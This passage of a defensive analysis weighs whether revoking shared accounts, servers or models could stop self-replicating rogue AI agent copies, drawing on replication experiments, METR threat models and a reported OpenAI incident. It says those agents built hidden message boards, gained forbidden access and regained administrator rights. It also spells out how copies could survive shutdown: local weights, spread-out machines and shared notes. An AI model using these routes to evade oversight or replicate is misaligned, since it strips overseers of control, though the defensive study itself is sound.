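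Freezing the money that pays for the cloud contract would also stop 60 copies, though not until the next bill is due. Money matters more here than it did for botnets, because running a capable model is expensive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a machine that can run a smaller open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour. A hundred such copies would cost $72,000 to $144,000 a month, whereas replacing a botnet of 10,000 computers once cost about $2,000. Copies on hijacked machines would pay nothing, so freezing their money would have little effect.

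Memory is the least familiar dependency. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) explains that many agents keep files between sessions and load them directly into the text the model reasons from. A new copy can therefore start with what earlier copies learned. If all copies read from one shared folder, whoever runs the storage can delete it. The copies would then know less and might repeat old mistakes, but they would still have their model and machines.

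The notes may also be on somebody else's website. In 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on outside sites without permission. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they reached at least 12 more sites than OpenAI had disclosed. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) puts the number at more than 10, citing six separate sets of investigators. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but removing the messages was up to the sites' owners, and outsiders had to find many of the sites.

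### Copies that call a company's model

A copy that calls a hosted model depends on the hosting company for every step it takes. Even if the copy has broken into a server on another continent, the model still runs on the company's machines. If the company stops responding to its calls, the copy still has its harness and some notes but no longer has a model.

The company can act narrowly, by closing one account, or broadly, by withdrawing the model. According to *US Locks Down Its Best AI; China Opens Its Own*, a US government order on 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The order was an export control measure unrelated to rogue copies, but it would have stopped any copies that relied on those models. It also cut off every paying customer, much as closing a hosting company cuts off its innocent tenants. Closing individual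 accounts avoids this harm, but it stops the copies only if the company has found all the accounts they use.

OpenAI has built a system that can centrally stop the models in its own research. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. A companion post, *Control Room*, describes the system, which tracks model workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system is connected to every research workload in which a model produces output, including agents in training and evaluation. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. Bots in a botnet, by contrast, keep running when they lose their command server and look for another.

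Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to interrupt most attempts at copying, since a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments by Air and colleagues. But the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, so a monitor that takes two hours to detect the problem would be too late.

Control Room also covers only what OpenAI runs, and OpenAI describes it as a system for research workloads. If Wren's copies were using a stolen customer account, OpenAI would first have to find that account among millions of legitimate ones. If they were running another developer's model on hijacked servers, OpenAI could not switch them off itself.

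### Copies that carry the model with them

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released one called GLM-5.2 at almost the same time as the US order against Anthropic. The Miami Herald notes that a company running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware isn't exposed to a future export order. Copies of an AI agent that ran an open-weight model on their own hardware would have the same protection.

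This works only if the weights are on the copies' own machines. Zhipu also offers GLM-5.2 as a service from its own servers, and copies that used the service would depend on Zhipu just as Wren depends on its model company. Investigators therefore need to find out both which model the copies use and where it runs.

If each of Wren's 100 copies has its own open-weight model, there is no model account to close. The best single action is then to cancel the cloud contract, which stops 60 copies. Each of the other 40 requires a separate clean-up.

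More generally, a copy needs a model and a machine, and it keeps running only if it has at least one working source of each. If sources fail independently, then

chance that a copy keeps running = (1 − chance that all its model sources fail) × (1 − chance that all its machines fail)

Assume defenders have a 90 percent chance of closing any given model account within a week, and a 20 percent chance of removing any given machine. The results for a copy with one machine are:

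| Source of the model | Calculation | Chance that the copy keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 0.1 × 0.8 | 8% |
| Two independent accounts | 0.19 × 0.8 | 15% |
| Weights on its own machine | 1 × 0.8 | 80% |

The percentages are invented, but the order of the results holds whenever accounts are easier to close than machines are to remove. A second account helps much less than having the weights, and it may not help at all if the company finds both accounts through the same payment card.

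Copies that run the model locally don't depend on a model company, but they depend more on scarce hardware. An agent with its own weights usually needs a server with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, and there are far fewer of these servers to hijack than ordinary computers. An agent that calls a hosted model can run on almost any cheap computer, because the heavy computation happens elsewhere.

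Copies that run on open-weight models may also be less capable. In the copying tests that Air and colleagues published in May 2026, the most successful open-weight model did as well as GPT-5.4, a closed model released that March, and better than every closed model in the tests from before 2026. That suggests open-weight models are a few months behind on this task, though Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February, succeeded more than twice as often as the best open-weight model. New abilities in closed models may therefore soon appear in open-weight models, which no company can switch off.

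### Copying onto other servers

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) was an early test of whether models could copy themselves. It split the job into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a model on new machines, and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each. But RepliBench scored the parts separately and never tested a model on the whole job. The institute later reported that the success rate on self-replication tasks had risen from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, and that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate in its evaluations.

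Air and colleagues, of the safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole job in 2026. Each run had two simulated machines on an isolated network. An agent on the first had to break into the second, install a model and harness there, and check that the new model responded. Nobody helped during the run, but the researchers had supplied a good deal beforehand:

- an instruction to break in and replicate
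- the target's address
- a target with one deliberately simple weakness, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them
- enough computing power on the target to run the model
- a harness that approved every command automatically

Closed models such as Claude and GPT can't copy their own weights because they have no access to them. They installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead, so their results measure skill at copying a model rather than self-copying in the strict sense.

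| Model doing the copying | Working copies, in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
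| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The headline rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability, and a criminal can often get past a refusal by rewording the request or retraining an open-weight model. The last column better reflects what the models did when simply asked. The samples are small, so the 33 percent for Qwen3.6-27B is consistent with a true rate of about 22 to 47 percent. Newer models have come out since and can probably do better.

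The main obstacle for the Claude models was setting up a working copy after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in every run but almost never got a working model running there. Opus 4.6 took control slightly less often but got a working model running 13 times as often overall. Anthropic's models thus became much better within nine months at the step that lets copies run without depending on a model company.

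Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. With Qwen3.5-122B, 9 percent of second-generation attempts and 6 percent of third-generation attempts succeeded, again excluding refusals. A lineage persists only if each copy makes more than one working copy, on average, before defenders remove it. At 6 percent per attempt, a copy would need about 17 attempts to make a working copy. If each attempt took an hour, that would take less than a day, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.

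So even a low success rate would be enough if suitable targets were plentiful, but they probably aren't. Every attempt in this calculation needs another server that has the right hardware, is reachable from the internet and is as badly protected as the ones in the laboratory. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would be the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

In one longer demonstration, Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Although the four machines were in different countries, they came from only three cloud companies. One of these, Spheron, supplied two of the machines and could have shut down half the population. Palisade had rented all four and ended the experiment after the third copy.

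### Two other tests, and what their copies still shared

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm the researchers built around an open-weight model. It used the computing power of the machines it had broken into, so it cost almost nothing to spread and a model company's safety controls couldn't affect it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and reached as many as seven generations. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not design the worm to hide.

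Not every machine on that network could run a large model. Hijacked machines with GPUs could run it for copies elsewhere, which makes them a shared dependency within the population. If five copies on small devices all use the model on one GPU server, isolating that server stops those five and the copy on the server itself. Such servers therefore matter more to a defender than other infected machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that revoking credentials, isolating machines and fixing their flaws still prevent such a worm from spreading.

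In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware. They warned in October that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices, with no central point to shut off. They expected such copies to be slow, with their number doubling over days.

The main test used eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that smaller models managed individual steps but couldn't combine them. When they left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later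 ones. The inherited notes clearly helped, and removing them would presumably slow down a population of copies.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's test software started the programs and told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman had themselves called the result an upper bound for this reason. It also reports that the imitation devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so the model ran on a separate server. That server was a central point, and switching it off would have stopped the test population from spreading.

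Zhou and Freeman warn about future models small enough to do without such a server. They roughly estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. They also split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or about 1,400 an hour.

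Splitting a model this way avoids the need for a GPU server, but each box held one piece of the model, so losing any box would halt the rest until another device took over its piece. If each box independently had a 2 percent chance of going offline on a given day, the chance of all 15 staying online that day would be 0.98^15, or about 74 percent. A population of copies could store spare pieces on other boxes, but each working copy would then need more devices.

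### Working outwards from one copy

Defenders who find one copy can search for others the way the rza system searched for a botnet's domains. A copy that calls a hosted model uses an account, and the model company can see which addresses used it, which card paid for it and which other accounts used the same card. A cloud company can do the same with its customer records. These records are more direct evidence than a log of domain lookups, but each company sees only its own. The model company might find all 100 copies of Wren without knowing who owns the 40 hijacked machines, while each owner would know of only one copy.

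Copies that carry their own weights leave no such record at a model company, so defenders have to look for signs on networks and machines. The most obvious sign is the size of the files, which is about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new victim to walking through a fine china shop swinging a ball and chain. He also said he knew of nobody who had done this outside a test with a model running locally.

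O'Reilly's point is convincing for an ordinary office network but weaker for companies that work with AI, where large model transfers are routine, as Air and colleagues point out. Those companies are also the most likely to have the GPU servers that copies need.

Defenders also need to know what a copy would do if it lost something it depends on. Blocking a captured copy's connections in a laboratory, as rza did with malware, would be useful but less conclusive than it was for malware, because an agent can look for substitutes that nobody put in its settings. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. Blocking that download would not have affected copies already running, just as removing a loader leaves its earlier infections in place. A copy that found no substitute for its model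 account in five laboratory runs might still find one in the sixth.

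## Judging whether one shutdown would stop every AI copy

McColo's closure cut off more than 450,000 bots in one night. It is natural to hope that a model company or a cloud provider could stop every copy of a rogue AI agent in the same way. That hope rests on four premises:

1. Every copy needs the shared resource.
2. Someone can revoke it.
3. Revocation is faster than replacement.
4. No survivor can rebuild the population.

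If all four are true, one shutdown ends the problem. If only the last is false, the shutdown still stops most or all of the copies, but only temporarily, as happened with Emotet.

### Does every copy need the same thing?

The bots in a botnet often shared a dependency, though usually at only one layer. Emotet's relays were spread over 144 networks, but every order passed through a few upper servers. Its operators could replace those servers by renting others. AI copies that call a closed model have a shared dependency that is even harder to replace, because a model whose weights have never leaked is available only from its developer and the developer's partners.

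But a copy may not need that particular model. Its harness can send requests to a different one, perhaps with worse results, so revoking access to one model stops every copy only if none of them can reach another. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that was already looking for other people's exposed models to hijack.

Copies that carry an open-weight model might still all need the same scarce type of server. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms*, reports that small models can set up the software for running a model on many kinds of hardware, which makes that shared dependence less likely. Small models are also less capable, so copies may have to trade some ability for a wider choice of machines.

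### Can anyone revoke it?

McColo ignored complaints for years and stayed online until two internet providers disconnected it. Avalanche had no single point where it could be cut off, so stopping it took authorities in 30 countries and the registries for more than 60 domain endings.

A scattered population of AI copies would probably look more like Avalanche. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch. Companies sell switches for their customers' own agents. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. That could stop a copy that relies on the customer's credentials, but not one that has found other credentials elsewhere.

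*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, concludes that no party could enforce a shutdown across a self-sustaining population of copies. Air and colleagues likewise write that there would be no single off switch. They are right that nobody has power over every copy, but defenders could still succeed by cooperating, as they did against Avalanche, which nobody had complete power over either. The hardest copies to reach would be those on hijacked machines in countries whose authorities won't help.

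In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Withdrawing a chip's authorisation would stop any AI copy running on it, whichever model the copy used. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without the mechanism would be unaffected, so copies could still have a large supply of usable chips for years.

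Revoking a widely used resource also does a lot of damage. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial companies around the world. A provider that shut down a major cloud service to stop a few copies would deliberately cause a similar outage. That might be right if the copies were causing comparable harm, but few companies would do it on suspicion alone.

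### Revocation against replacement at OpenAI

The closest thing to a real test of whether revocation is faster than replacement took place inside OpenAI in July 2026. Agents were taking cybersecurity tests in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had turned an internal service for software packages into a shared message board. Their activity crashed the service on 4 July. The next day OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service also cleared the message board.

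OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and about a day later, on 8 July, an agent set up a replacement board on the same service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that more than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. About 1,200 agents used the board in the week to 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

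The people in charge of the response on 5 July did not understand what the board was for, so their response was a repair rather than a failed takedown. But it still exposes a gap in the argument from malware. OpenAI's technical report notes that the agents who built the second board ran on a model trained while the first one existed. OpenAI had removed the infrastructure but kept the model, which may have learned in training to look for such channels. Clearing the board was therefore a little like seizing a botnet's servers while leaving its operator free.

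The second response targeted many dependencies at once. OpenAI began stopping the tests in response to an alert on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The same day, they blocked the test from running and cut the agents' environment off from the package service. By 23 July, they had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and they had locked away the weights. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version, which had little traffic.

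This supports the premise for a hosted model, since the agents could replace a message board but not the model they ran on. The company owned both the model and most of the machines, but it still took four days to shut down the workloads that staff knew about and ten to deal with the last version.

The slowest step came earlier, when an alert on 27 June led staff to the message board and they decided that the test could continue. According to Axios, OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that when a monitor flags dangerous behaviour, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With the 35 seconds that Control Room needs to stop a model, the delay after an alarm could be just over half an hour. The quickest copies in the experiments by Air and colleagues took about as long, so even a prompt alarm would leave little margin.

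Revocation can also leave behind material that other agents can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Emotet returned in a similar way, through machines that TrickBot had already infected.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

This premise has failed more often than the other three in malware cases, though people did the rebuilding. An AI copy rebuilding by itself would need several skills. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides autonomous replication into four key capabilities and finds that all four are required. A surviving copy that lacks one of them can keep running but cannot restart the population alone.

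In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a threat model of rogue replication. METR considered whether agents could acquire money and computing power, make more copies and avoid being shut down, and it doubted that authorities could shut down well-hidden groups of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, adds that shutting down servers and monitoring calls to a company's model become ineffective once a system can replicate reliably. This applies only to copies that have their own weights and enough independent machines, because the others still stop when a model company closes their account.

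The main objection to METR's threat model is that sellers of computing power could shut such copies out of most of the supply. Capable models need chips that relatively few companies sell or rent out in quantity, and those companies could vet their customers more carefully. Copies that did more work would also use more chips and money, which would make them easier to notice. Legitimate companies would have far more hardware and run better models.

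These two views are mostly compatible, because one is about eliminating the copies and the other is about suppressing them. Sellers could deny copies 95 percent of the supply, and still nobody might ever find the last few groups. The main disagreement is over how much harm a small population could do. If the remaining supply could run 2,000 copies, that would be far fewer than a large AI company could run, but more than the number of agents that shared the message board in July. Those agents had a very capable model and OpenAI's hardware, which hidden copies would probably lack.

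*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every copy an agent makes. Registered agents would refuse to relay transactions for an unregistered copy and could have a duty to report it. This proposal has the same limit, since it would not stop anyone from running an open-weight model on outside hardware, but it would reduce what an unregistered copy could obtain.

In February and March 2026, METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation,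 or kept one going against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

The newer finding is compatible with the 2024 threat model, because a company searching its own machines has powers that police searching the whole internet do not. The July incident fits the newer finding well, since the agents lost their model within days of OpenAI treating the matter as urgent. A hidden population would also need stealth and the ability to anticipate an adversary, and METR found agents much weaker at both than at engineering. But the assessment is nine months old, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

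Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six to 12 months, Ortutay reports. The computer scientist Vishal Misra sees the summer's incidents differently. He says the agents did what they had been trained to do and the security of the sandboxes was "extremely lax". If Misra is right, better sandboxes may prevent more harm than better takedowns, at least for agents that start inside an AI company.

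### Fifty copies

A shutdown that misses some copies can still be very useful. Suppose that of 50 copies, 30 use one model account, 15 have their own weights and run on servers paid for from one account, and 5 are separate from the rest and from each other. Revoking both accounts would stop 45 copies, or 90 percent. The other 5 would have to double about 3.3 times to get back to 50.

In general, removing a fraction r of the copies means the survivors must multiply by 1/(1 − r), so

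doublings gained = log₂(1 / (1 − r))

| What defenders remove | Copies left | Doublings needed to return to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The server account | 35 | 0.5 |
| The model account | 20 | 1.3 |
| Both accounts | 5 | 3.3 |
| Both accounts and 4 of the separate copies | 1 | 5.6 |

Finding those 4 separate copies gains 2.3 doublings. Closing the model account first gains only 1.3, although it stops 30 copies.

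The rule assumes that the survivors grow at the same rate as before. Suppose that, on average, each copy makes a new one every five days and defenders find and remove each copy after ten days. The population then doubles about once a week, and 3.3 doublings take 23 days. Growth could slow after the shutdown, because the survivors may have depended on money or notes from the others and defenders will be searching harder. If defenders cut the average time to removal to five days, copies disappear as fast as new ones appear and growth stops. But the 5 survivors managed without a shared account, so they may also be better than average at finding new resources.

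A small population can also die out by chance. If copying and removal happen independently and at constant rates, then

chance that one copy's lineage dies out = removal rate / copying rate

as long as copying is the faster of the two. In this example the chance is one half. All 5 lineages die out with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent, while a single survivor's lineage does so half the time. Removing 90 percent of the copies is therefore good suppression, but it leaves a 97 percent chance that the population persists unless defenders also find the survivors faster.

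Whether defenders need to close both accounts on the same day depends on how the copies react. Suppose defenders close the model account first and the server account after the remaining copies have doubled in number, and every new copy gets its model and server the same way its parent did. The 20 copies left after the first closure grow to 40, of which 30 use the server account, so the second closure leaves 10. If defenders had closed both accounts at the start, the 5 survivors would also have grown to 10 by then. The delay lets extra copies operate in the meantime but doesn't change how many remain.

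Suppose the 15 copies on the server account respond to the first closure by placing their new copies on separate machines. When defenders close the server account, 25 copies remain instead of 10, and one more doubling brings the population back to 50.

### Where the comparison with botnets breaks down

The most important difference between an AI copy and a bot is how each reacts when it runs out of fallbacks. A bot waits for orders, but an agent might look for new accounts, money or machines. If the copies are acting on their own, there is also no operator to arrest.

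An AI copy may also have no update channel like the one police used against Emotet and Qakbot. The closest equivalent would be a shared message board or memory. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents, and that when one agent asked the group to hold off, others waited. Defenders who controlled such a board could perhaps pause some copies. But a copy can disregard a message, whereas a bot carries out any correctly signed order.

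Other differences favour the defenders. A capable model needs scarce hardware and money, and its copies are likely to make similar mistakes, fall for the same decoys and leave similar patterns in logs. A detection rule based on one copy might therefore find others that share no accounts with it. This similarity can also hurt the defenders, because a gap that lets one copy through will probably let through the rest. On 9 July two of OpenAI's agents independently gained the same forbidden access to the machines that hosted their sandboxes.

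Defenders who have the weights can also run an isolated copy hundreds of times to test whether it finds substitutes for its accounts, which they can't do with a criminal gang. Even if it finds none in 300 runs, its true success rate could be as high as 1 percent. If 50 copies are at large and each independently has a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one finds a substitute is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent.

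### What defenders should do

Defenders should map the copies' dependencies before they act, including those of copies that don't use the shared accounts, because how long the shutdown's effect lasts depends on these separate copies. Meanwhile, the copies multiply and may do harm. If the copies can't react to a revocation, defenders lose nothing by closing each account as soon as they find it. Agents that can read an error message and reason about it probably will react, so defenders should usually prepare several revocations and carry them out together, unless the harm is too serious to wait. Limits set in advance also help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests caps on resources, the number of agents and total spending, which would limit how many copies one overlooked account could support.

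Preserving evidence can reveal dependencies that the first map missed. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI also moved the model's weights to restricted storage, so that investigators could still study the model, and removed the other available copies. Evidence also matters for diplomacy. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

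Defenders have to keep watching for survivors for several doubling times. At the growth rate in the example, one overlooked copy would on average become 2 after a week and more than 50 after six weeks, so finding nothing in the first week is weak evidence that no copies are left. Searches that start with the heaviest activity also tend to miss quiet copies, like the low-traffic version that OpenAI found six days after the main shutdown. Defenders also need to replace every key the copies could have read, including any left in storage, before another agent finds it.
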